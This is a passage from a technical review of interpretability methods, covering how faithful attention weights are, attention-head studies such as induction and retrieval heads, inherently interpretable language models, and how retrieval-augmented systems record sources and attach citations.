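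Developers can also use training to make attention more informative or less informative. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed that developers can train a model to give little attention to words it still relies on.

Tutek and Šnajder tried to make attention more informative. They suspected that training a recurrent network only to classify texts gives it no reason to preserve the word at each position, so the vector there drifts away from the word that a heatmap would shade. They tested several remedies. One, called tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each position's vector h and the word's original vector e:

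$$\mathcal L_{\text{tying}}=\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert_2^2$$

T is the number of words and δ is the strength of the penalty. Another remedy hides 15% of the words and trains the network to predict them while it learns to classify. The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over five runs, and in brackets the change after shuffling the trained attention weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
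|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Both remedies made the models depend more on their attention weights, at a cost of no more than 2.7 points of F1. Tutek and Šnajder then examined why the ordinary models had been so robust. The classifier's score before conversion to a probability is a weighted average of the scores that each position's vector would receive alone:

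$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(W h_t+b)$$

In one SST sentence, most positions in the ordinary model would have given nearly the same probability on their own as the whole sentence, so shuffling the weights makes little difference. Across the AG News test set, the average probability from a single position was 0.887 with ordinary training and 0.615 with tying. These results support Serrano and Smith's conclusion about recurrent encoders.

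Keeping more information about each word in its vector did little to change how the model responded to altered attention weights. Adding each word's original vector to the network's output raised the mutual information between words and vectors on IMDb from about 2.5 to 5.0, close to the 5.2 reached with tying. But Tutek and Šnajder report that this version responded to altered weights much like one that stored the two vectors side by side, which lost 14.0 points on IMDb when its weights were shuffled, almost the same as with ordinary training.

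Greater dependence on the weights also does not show that they mark the right words. Most of the datasets have no human annotations of the relevant words, and Tutek and Šnajder call their methods "by no means" foolproof. Adding layers also weakened the effect on IMDb. With three recurrent layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary model's score by only 1.4 points and the tied model's by 21.3, although results on other datasets were inconsistent.

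### Scaling words for the task

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave each word in the vocabulary an extra score that does not depend on its context. The model multiplies this score by the attention weight when it combines the vectors:

$$c=\sum_i h_i\,\alpha_i\,s_{x_i}$$

Here s is the score for word x at position i. In the simplest version, the model learns one number per word, multiplies the word's original vector by it, and adds up the entries. For example, if the vector is (0.5, −0.2, 0.9) and the learned number is 2, the score is 2.4. They tested this and two more elaborate versions with five kinds of encoder, including BERT, on five datasets. F1 mostly stayed about the same.

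The improvement from scaling depends on how one uses the weights to rank words. With one of the two attention types they tried, deleting the word with the largest raw weight changed the prediction in 8.4% of texts without scaling and 7.3% with the simplest version of scaling. When they multiplied each weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, scaling raised the figure from 11.7% to 14.0%. They also deleted words in ranked order until the prediction changed. With raw weights, scaling reduced the share of words they had to delete from 44% to 39%. When they included the gradient, it reduced the share from 32% to 17%.

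The formula explains most of this. The gradient with respect to α includes the factor s, but a heatmap of α omits it, much as a heatmap of a gated transformer omits the gate. A word can have a large weight and a score near zero. The added scores therefore improve explanations that include them more than they improve the usual heatmap.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the gradient version in their scaled models with three other methods, including word deletion and integrated gradients, in unscaled models. The gradient version needed fewer deletions in 40 of 50 cases. But this may be because the scaled models' predictions are easier to change, since in most cases scaling also reduced the number of deletions the other methods needed.

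### Language models that train on missing words

More recent work has built explanations other than attention weights into language models during training. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced an 8-billion-parameter model that the company says can trace any token it generates back to its input, concepts people understand, and its training data.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for calling its explanations faithful. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input, and the change must be of a kind that the model encountered in training. They write the first condition as

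$$\left|\Delta\ell_y-\hat\Delta\ell_y\right|\le\xi$$

where ℓ is the model's score for output token y before softmax, Δℓ is the observed change in it, Δ̂ℓ is the change the explanation predicts, and ξ is the tolerance. Suppose an explanation gives the word "France" a score of 1.5. If hiding "France" lowers the output score by 1.4, the explanation is accurate to within 0.1.

The second condition addresses Bastings and Filippova's objection that deleting a word may produce an input unlike any the model was trained on. Steerling-8B is trained to restore words replaced with a mask token, and it generates text by filling in blocks of 64 masks, so text with a masked word is a normal input for it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) had already used masking this way when adapting trained models to a task, while Steerling-8B uses it from the start of training.

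Madsen and colleagues score input words with integrated gradients, using the mask token's vector as the baseline. They say the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask to the word. But masking replaces a whole token, so the model was trained only on the two ends of the path, not on the blends between them. The four interpretability measures they track during training all concern concepts, and none compares the input scores with the effect of masking.

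The concept explanations have a stronger mathematical basis. Before choosing a token, the model divides its final vector into contributions from more than 33,000 named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones that it learns itself, and a remainder. The last step is linear, so the output score is exactly the sum of the three parts:

$$\ell_y=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

Here k̂ is the named part, û is the unnamed part, ε is the remainder, and W_y is the row of learned numbers for token y. After the final stage of training, k̂ and û together supplied 89% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes concepts without names, so it does not mean that a person could understand 89% of an answer.

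An early failure shows why the second condition matters. When Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the model after its main training, roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength. They attribute this to the lack of such additions in training. After they included some in training, the average score for how strongly the chosen concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

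The claim about training data is weaker than the company's word "trace" suggests. The system retrieves training passages that resemble the output in its internal representation, which is closer to searching for similar text than to giving a faithful citation. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that these passages caused the output.

### What it costs

The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 processors. Training then continued on another 150 billion tokens. Training also required concept labels for the text, which Madsen and colleagues produced with an automated system. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, using 2 to 16 times as much computation. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 but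 more than 18 points behind three of the five models in that comparison.

To estimate how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer caused a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with scale, and the harm did not grow as scale increased. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the layer accounts for about 4% of the parameters.

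It is less clear how much masking, which the input explanations depend on, harms the model. The comparisons with and without concepts kept the training method the same, and the researchers measured loss differently for left-to-right and masked models. Too much masking did do harm. As the share of hidden words rose past half during the main run, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, began to fall and eventually dropped about a quarter from its peak. Further training with a more even range of masking and better data raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

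### Which question an explanation answers

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested a different property of integrated gradients: the scores should add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline. In Steerling-8B, the error shrank as the calculation used more steps. It remained large in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, because the choice of subnetworks changed along the path from the baseline to the real input. Scores that add up correctly may still fail to predict the effect of removing words, and Nguyen found that the two tests can disagree.

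Even an accurate score can mislead if it is unclear which influence it measures. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already written help it predict "noir", while the English word "black" supplies the meaning. Nguyen measured both kinds of influence in the mixture-of-experts model on 120 questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own words received 29% of it and the question 25%. To learn how the question shaped the answer, a researcher should keep the generated words fixed and divide the credit among the words of the prompt. Otherwise, a large score for the model's own words could be mistaken for evidence that the prompt hardly mattered.

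## Finding what individual attention heads do

A heatmap shows which words a head attended to. But a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and they do different things with those words. One may copy a name into the answer, while another attends to the same name and has almost no effect on the answer. Some researchers therefore study one head at a time. They form a hypothesis about what the head does, then change the head and check whether the output changes as predicted.

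### Heads that follow grammar

Early work on transformers only observed the heads. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated the word to which a head gave the largest weight as its prediction of a grammatical link, and compared these predictions with an annotated collection of newspaper text. One of BERT's 144 heads matched direct objects to their verbs correctly 86.8% of the time, and another matched words such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time. Always choosing the word at the best fixed distance was correct only 40.0% and 51.7% of the time, respectively.

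Some high scores were barely better than the fixed-distance rule's. One head linked the parts of compound nouns correctly 70.4% of the time, but the rule scored 70.2%. No head did well across all grammatical relations. The best scored 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that specialised in one relation but none that could analyse a whole sentence.

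Even a head with a very regular pattern may not do what the pattern suggests. A head that attends from "cake" to "baked" could be copying the verb's tense or meaning, or hardly anything if the value vector is short. When researchers search 144 heads, a few will probably match a given relation fairly well by chance.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separated these two questions mathematically. Without the scaling factor, they write a head's weights A and its output h at position i as

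$$A=\text{softmax}\left(x^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x\right),\qquad h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

The product of the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends. The product of the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determines what the head adds to the receiving position from the positions it attends to. A heatmap of the attention weights, A, shows only where the head attends.

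The two parts can combine to produce mistakes. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The query-key part makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The value-output part then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came last, because it works from "keep" alone. So the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The weight on "keep" would look sensible in a heatmap, and the mistake is visible only in the value-output part.

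In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks, researchers can calculate a head's effect on the output directly from these matrices. With a second layer, a head in the first layer can alter the query, key or value that a head in the second uses. Elhage and colleagues attribute misleading attention patterns in such models to these interactions.

### Ablation and activation patching

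An ablation removes everything a head adds, whereas Serrano and Smith erased single attention weights. Researchers run the model normally, then run it again with the head's output replaced by zeros or by its average over many texts. The average is often better because zeros, like deleted words, may be unlike anything the model processed in training.

Activation patching uses two prompts that call for different answers, and can show what information a head carries. Take these two:

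- "Dr Patel phoned. Later, Dr"
- "Dr Lopez phoned. Later, Dr"

Suppose the model gives "Patel" a probability of 0.80 after the first prompt and 0.02 after the second. A researcher saves one head's output at the final "Dr" in the first run, then substitutes it for that head's output in the second run. If the probability of "Patel" rises to 0.55, the patch has restored (0.55 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or 68%, of the difference. If it stays at 0.02, the head probably did not carry the name, or did not carry it alone.

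In both runs, a head that copies the name would attend to the word after the first "Dr". Its weights would be the same, so patching only the weights would change nothing. To test where the head attends, the researcher needs prompts that differ in that respect:

- "Dr Patel phoned Mr Lopez. Later, Dr"
- "Mr Patel phoned Dr Lopez. Later, Dr"

The second prompt keeps the names in place and switches the titles. If using the head's weights from the first run makes the model answer "Patel" to the second prompt, the weights themselves determined which name the model used. Shuffling weights at random, as in Jain and Wallace's test, doesn't let researchers predict a particular answer.

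### Induction heads

The head in this example would be an induction head. In a sequence A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes the model more likely to write B again. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer models and worked out how they operate:

1. In the first layer, another head attends from each token to the one before it. At B, it adds the information that the previous token was A.
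2. In the second layer, the key at B includes that information.
3. The query at the second A matches keys that follow an earlier A, so the induction head puts its weight on B.
4. The value-output part copies B, which raises its probability as the next token.

The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so it also works on random tokens. After "lamp seven green lamp", an induction head favours "seven". Researchers therefore measure this behaviour by repeating a random sequence and averaging the attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

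Elhage and colleagues caution that readers of heatmaps can misjudge a head if they don't know how other heads use its output. In this example, the induction head's weight on "seven" is very informative, but the first-layer head, which attends from "seven" back to the first "lamp", seems irrelevant to the answer unless one knows that the induction head needs it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) counts a head as an induction head only if it passes two tests, one for where it attends and one for whether its output raises the probability of the attended token. The paper also proposes that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which it measures by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

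They also changed the design of the model. A one-layer model can't form an induction head because no earlier head is available to supply the previous token. Olsson and colleagues let each key blend in the key before it:

$$k_j\leftarrow\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a learned number and σ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in in-context learning that they had lacked, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. But for their largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and relied mainly on correlations.

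Later work supports the narrow claim about copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads did little harm. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. On repeated sequences of 128 tokens, the rest of the network contained only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and the new models copied better.

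The broader claim has done less well. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt used a form of activation patching. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

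$$S=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{shuffled prompt, head patched})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{shuffled prompt})$$

Yin and Steinhardt then ablated induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on tasks with ten examples each. Removing function vector heads hurt performance more. Removing induction heads also seemed to matter, but some of them scored highly as function vector heads too. When the top 2% of function vector heads were left in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads.

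The disagreement comes partly from using different measures. Induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters when measured by Olsson and colleagues' comparison of early and late tokens, although the gap was smaller in larger models. An induction head can therefore be responsible for repeating a name but not for the model's ability to learn a task from examples.

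Scores based on attention patterns also do not measure how much a head matters. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads with scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small models, compared with an expected score of about 0.011 for a random head. Removing the top head clearly hurt copying in three of the models, but in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did more harm than removing the head.

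### Retrieval heads in long documents

Copying also matters when a model answers from a long document. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for the heads that do this copying with a test called needle in a haystack. They inserted a short sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question it could answer only from the needle. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

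A head scores a hit when the token it attends to most lies in the needle and is the same token that the model is writing. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies in this way:

$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{\left|g_h\cap k\right|}{|k|}$$

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set that head h copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and between 45% and 73% scored zero on every test.

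The score alone doesn't show that a head copies the right token, since the head may attend to it while another part of the model does the copying. Wu and colleagues therefore masked the heads. With the top 50 masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads did much less harm. When only some retrieval heads were masked, the models often gave partial answers that mentioned the sandwich but not the park. Masking more of them led to fluent but made-up answers, such as advice to go to the beach.

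Similar effects appeared in more ordinary tasks with Mistral 7B. When the model answered questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by up to 23.1%, while masking other heads made no significant difference. Retrieval heads also mattered when the model reasoned in writing before answering. When it answered general-knowledge questions directly, masking these heads had little effect, presumably because the answers came from parametric memory. For such questions, even the weights of a genuine retrieval head are little help in identifying where the answer came from.

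The retrieval score also misses some heads that matter. It counts only exact copies, so a head that finds "vegetarian" in a document and helps the model write "doesn't eat meat" gets no credit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) instead scores a head by how strongly its output favours the answer token, comparing what the head adds from the relevant passage with what it adds from the rest of the text. On a long-context test that requires more than matching words, removing the top-scoring heads ruined performance sooner than removing heads chosen by attention, in all six configurations tested.

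Scores based only on attention can also select different heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two such scores. One checks whether a head's largest weight falls on the needle when the model is about to answer, and the other measures attention from the answer's tokens to the needle. Of the heads that either score selected, both selected only 47% in one model and 22% in another.

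In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that the active heads also change from one token of an answer to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads copied from the needle at least once, but on average only 13 did so per token. Lin and colleagues masked the heads that were active for each token and had the model write the token again. This did far more damage than masking an equal number of the usual top-ranked heads.

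Their figures also show a problem with averaging attention over all heads, as some heatmaps do. If 13 heads put all their weight on the word being copied and the other 1,011 put none there, the average weight on that word is only 0.013.

Comparisons with random sets of heads also need care, because removing any one of a few critical heads causes serious damage. *HeadMem* (2026) reports that masking 16 retrieval heads in a Llama model did more harm than masking 20 of 23 random sets of the same size. In the most harmful random sets, a single critical head accounted for the damage. When five random sets were masked with the critical heads left in place, the model scored between 69.0 and 86.1, compared with 82.5 when intact and 54.4 with the retrieval heads masked. A study with only one random set could easily have found no difference between retrieval heads and random ones.

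### Why a head attended where it did

Masking can show that a head copies a word, but not why it copies that word rather than another. Anthropic ran into this problem with attribution graphs, which map how a model produced a particular output. The nodes are features, patterns in the model's vectors that people can often label, for example as "name of an aunt or uncle". The lines between them show how much one feature contributed to another.

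Anthropic's earlier graphs kept the attention weights fixed at the values the model had computed, which made the contributions easy to add up. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that these graphs therefore don't show why the model attended where it did. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph had a strong line from the first "Sally" to the answer, which in effect explained only that the model wrote "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally".

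Kamath and colleagues turned to the score that softmax converts into the weight. If the vectors at the query and key positions are each a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_k=\sum_a\sum_b u_a^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,v_b+\text{remainder}$$

Here u_a are the features at the query position, v_b are those at the key position, and the remainder covers what the features don't capture. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score.

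In a longer version of the prompt, the model reads about Aunt Mary Sue and then has to complete "Aunt Mary". Two matches raised the attention score for "Sue": the "Mary" feature matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature matched itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, if these matches contributed 3.0 and 2.0 and the two cross-pairs 0.1 each, the matches would account for 5.0 of the total score of 5.2.

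A second calculation divides each line in the graph among the heads that carried it. The contribution of head h is

$$a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{\top}O_hV_h\,v_s\right)\times\text{attention}_h(p_s,p_t)$$

where a_s and a_t are the strengths of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, and p_s and p_t are their positions. O_h and V_h are the head's output and value matrices. The attention weight is the last factor, and the term in brackets measures how well the head converts the source feature into the target one.

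Kamath and colleagues tested these explanations by intervening on the model. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only in its effect on the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads responded when the colour fitted the fruit, and another responded when it didn't. Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention from the colour to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from yes to no. The word "banana" mattered in both cases, but the answer depended on which heads attended to it.

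The method explains a score more completely than a weight. Because of softmax, a high score produces a large weight only if the other scores are lower. Kamath and colleagues can calculate what lowered the other scores, but someone still has to search the results by hand for what mattered. In one multiple-choice example, they also could not fully trace how the model recognised the correct option, because the part that the features failed to capture hid some of the inputs.

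To find a simpler way to divide up attention scores, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space that queries and keys share into a few groups of directions that people can interpret (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*). Scores are high when a query and a key line up within one of these groups.

### Heads with several functions

A head that behaves consistently on one kind of prompt may do something else on another. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining a head across ordinary text and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found that one head helps measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. They found that the same head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Ablating this head would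 disrupt all three functions at once, so a drop in performance on ordinary text wouldn't show which one the model had needed.

Even a description of a single function can misstate which inputs it covers. From the examples, the head seemed to join the parts of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

Conversely, a narrow set of prompts can make a general function look specialised. Kamath and colleagues found a head that attended to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues saw no multiple-choice questions among the ordinary texts that activated it most. In those texts, the head appeared to find whatever earlier content the model was about to repeat, including the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general function, but they have not been able to define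 it precisely enough to test.

Another head that Luger and colleagues studied shows why highlighted words can be so misleading in the middle layers. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "a real laugh", so a heatmap would have highlighted a word that had nothing to do with either country. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

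Ablation can understate what a head does, because other heads can take over. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get the full effect. When they prevented the remaining heads from changing their attention, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. When Lin and colleagues masked active retrieval heads, other heads also began to copy from the needle. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero once they had masked 20 heads. But if the replacements had preserved the correct answer, a simple ablation would have suggested that the original heads did nothing. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using it.

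### When a weight is informative

Suppose a model summarises a contract and writes that the notice period is "90 days", while one attention head puts a weight of 0.8 on "90" in clause 12. By itself, the weight shows only where that head attended. It becomes good evidence about where the number came from if earlier intervention experiments have shown that the head copies such tokens into answers on similar prompts. Researchers could also block the head's attention to "90", or replace the head's output with its output on a contract that gives 60 days, and see whether the answer changes.

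Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, show that the weights of well-chosen heads can also be useful in practice. They selected heads using a few examples of realistic questions and added up these heads' attention to each part of a long text. The model performed more than 10% better on two multi-step reasoning tests when given only the highest-scoring parts than when given the whole text. The weights can therefore be used to locate relevant text, although a passage can be relevant without the model having used it.

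A small weight is harder to interpret than a large one. If the known copying heads put little weight on clause 12, one of the many other heads that sometimes retrieve may have copied the number, or the information may have passed through another position first. Even a weight that correctly identifies clause 12 as the source does not explain why the model copied from there rather than from clause 7, which gives a different notice period. Explaining that requires analyzing the queries and keys, which researchers have so far done for only a small number of heads and prompts.

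## What a retrieval system records and how citations are attached

Suppose an employee asks a RAG system how much notice the company must give to end a supplier contract. Clause 12 says 90 days, while clause 7, which covers a single service, says 30. Software has to find the right contract and clause before the model can answer from them. The software can log each step, and the citations beside the answer usually point to something in that log.

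### One question, step by step

The software splits the company's documents into passages and gives each one an identifier. It then scores the passages against a search query based on the question and inserts the few with the highest scores into the model's input. The model answers "90 days", and the system displays a marker that links the answer to clause 12.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
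|---|---|---|
| Passage and identifier in the index | The text was available to search | Whether the search found it |
| Search query | What the system searched for | Whether that was what the employee meant |
| Ranking scores | How closely each passage matched the query | Whether a high-scoring passage contains the answer |
| Text inserted into the input | What the model received | Which parts the model used |
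| Answer | What the model wrote | Where the content came from |
| Citation marker | Which passage the system linked to the claim | Whether that passage supports the claim or influenced it |

Such a log is better for ruling a passage out than for showing that the model used it. If clause 12 was not in the input, the model can't have copied "90" from it in this run. If clause 12 was there, the log would be the same whether the model read the number in it, found the same number in another passage, or guessed it because 90 days is a common notice period.

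Proving that a system used the sources it retrieved takes an experiment. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It answered about 70% correctly with a Wikipedia index from the year in question, and at most 12% with the index from the other year. The answers clearly depended on the index, but this result can't show which passage produced a particular answer.

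### Document probabilities in the original model

Lewis and colleagues' system also calculated something that most current systems don't. It ran the generator separately on each retrieved passage and averaged the predictions, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better:

$$p(z\mid x)\propto\exp\left(d(z)^{\top}q(x)\right),\qquad p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

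Here x is the question, z is a passage, and y is the answer. The vectors q(x) and d(z) represent the question and the passage, and the sum covers the top five or ten passages. The values p(z|x) work like attention weights over documents, since the system compares vectors, applies softmax, and forms a weighted sum. But this sum is the probability of the finished answer, with no further layers after it, so anyone with the numbers can calculate exactly how much each passage added to that probability.

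In the contract example, suppose the retriever gives clause 7 a probability of 0.6 and clause 12 a probability of 0.4. The generator writes "90" with probability 0.10 after reading clause 7 and 0.95 after reading clause 12. The total is

$$0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.95=0.06+0.38=0.44$$

Clause 12 supplied 0.38 of the 0.44, or 86%, although the retriever had ranked it second. This share, called the document posterior, looks very much like an explanation of the answer.

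Training makes the weight a system gives a passage look more like an explanation of its output. *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021), which applies Lewis and colleagues' design to filling in missing facts, notes that the system learns to give more weight to passages that help it generate the correct tokens. Nobody has to label the right passages. When Lewis and colleagues used their system to check factual claims, in 71% of cases the top passage came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence.

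But the posterior can't show whether the generator took its answer from a passage or from what it learned in training. Suppose it had learned in training that such contracts require 90 days, and wrote "90" with probability 0.95 whichever clause it read. The shares would then equal the retriever's probabilities, and clause 7 would get 60% of the credit for an answer it contradicts. To detect this, someone would have to run the generator without a passage and compare the results.

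Lewis and colleagues saw something similar in a quiz clue that their system wrote about Hemingway. They were using a version called RAG-Token, which averages over the passages again for every token:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\prod_i\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$$

Here y_i is the next token and y_{<i} is the answer so far. RAG-Token can combine facts from different passages, whereas RAG-Sequence scores the whole answer against one passage at a time. Suppose two passages each have a probability of 0.5. With the first passage, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to one fact and 0.1 to another. With the second passage, those probabilities are reversed. RAG-Sequence then gives the two facts together a probability of 0.08, while RAG-Token gives them 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20.

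In the Hemingway clue, the posterior was high for a passage naming *The Sun Also Rises* when the system wrote "Sun", and for another passage when it wrote *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the posterior flattened. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the generator could finish the titles from parametric memory. To test this, they gave a version without retrieval the words "The Sun", and it completed the title correctly.

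### One prompt for all the passages

Later systems stopped averaging over documents. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes an early alternative, Fusion-in-Decoder, which joins the passages so that the model can attend to all of them while it writes. The usual design today places them together in one prompt, and the model computes a single probability for the answer given everything:

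$$p(y\mid x,z_1,z_2,\ldots,z_k)$$

The model can now compare passages and detect that clause 7 covers only one service, which is impossible when each run of the generator includes just one clause. But the formula has no separate term for each document, so it can't be used to assign each document a share of the answer. The retriever's scores help determine which passages enter the prompt, and often their order, but they are not used to calculate the answer. A log may still list a score of 0.6 beside clause 7, which a reader could easily mistake for the clause's share of the answer.

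### Language models that look up the next word

Some designs go further than the original RAG model in connecting stored text to the output. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a nearest-neighbour language model. They ran a trained model over 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and stored a vector for the context at every position, together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, their system finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one, gives closer ones more weight, and adds up the weights for each next word. It then mixes the result with the ordinary model's prediction:

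$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

A λ of 0.25 worked best on text similar to the stored text, and 0.65 worked best when the stored text came from a different field than the model's training data.

In one example, the text describes a New Zealand rugby team and stops at "Having made a significant impact on the". The correct next word was "development", and the ordinary model gave it a probability of 0.124. The lookup returned a sentence about the same team's captain that ended the same way, and this sentence received 0.998 of the neighbours' weight. With λ at 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124, or about 0.34, of which the stored sentence supplied about 73%.

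This is a much more direct record of influence than a list of retrieved passages, but it can produce a poor citation. In another example, the text describes the mushroom *Mycena maculata* and continues "In age, it". The closest stored sentence described how a different fungus develops at maturity, and it raised the probability of "develops". That sentence influenced the output without supporting any claim about *Mycena maculata*, which is the reverse of post-rationalisation.

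### Four ways to attach a citation

When all the passages are in one prompt, the system needs another way to choose which to cite. The simplest is to number the passages and ask the model to write a number after each sentence. The prompt used in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) asks for exactly one citation per sentence. The model predicts the number as it predicts any other token. Software can check that the numbered passage exists, but the number is not a record of what happened inside the model. In *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), four models with 3 to 15 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of the answers that came from memory. They cited answers taken from the passages about as often, so the presence of a citation is almost no evidence of where an answer came from.

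Another method adds citations after the answer is complete. A program or a second model compares each sentence with the documents and picks a document that matches. If clause 12 and an internal memo both give 90 days, the matcher may cite either, regardless of which one the answering model used. Abbas and colleagues point out that choosing citations this way automatically produces agreement between the sentence and its source, so a later check for agreement can't reveal that the sentence came from somewhere else. The citation may still be faithful, because the answering model may have used the cited document.

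Software can also copy quotations directly from the source. The programmer Simon Willison describes a pattern by Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting, in which the quoted words never pass through the model, so the model can't invent or alter them. The quotation can still be badly chosen, for example if it includes the 30 days in clause 7 but omits the sentence that limits the clause to one service.

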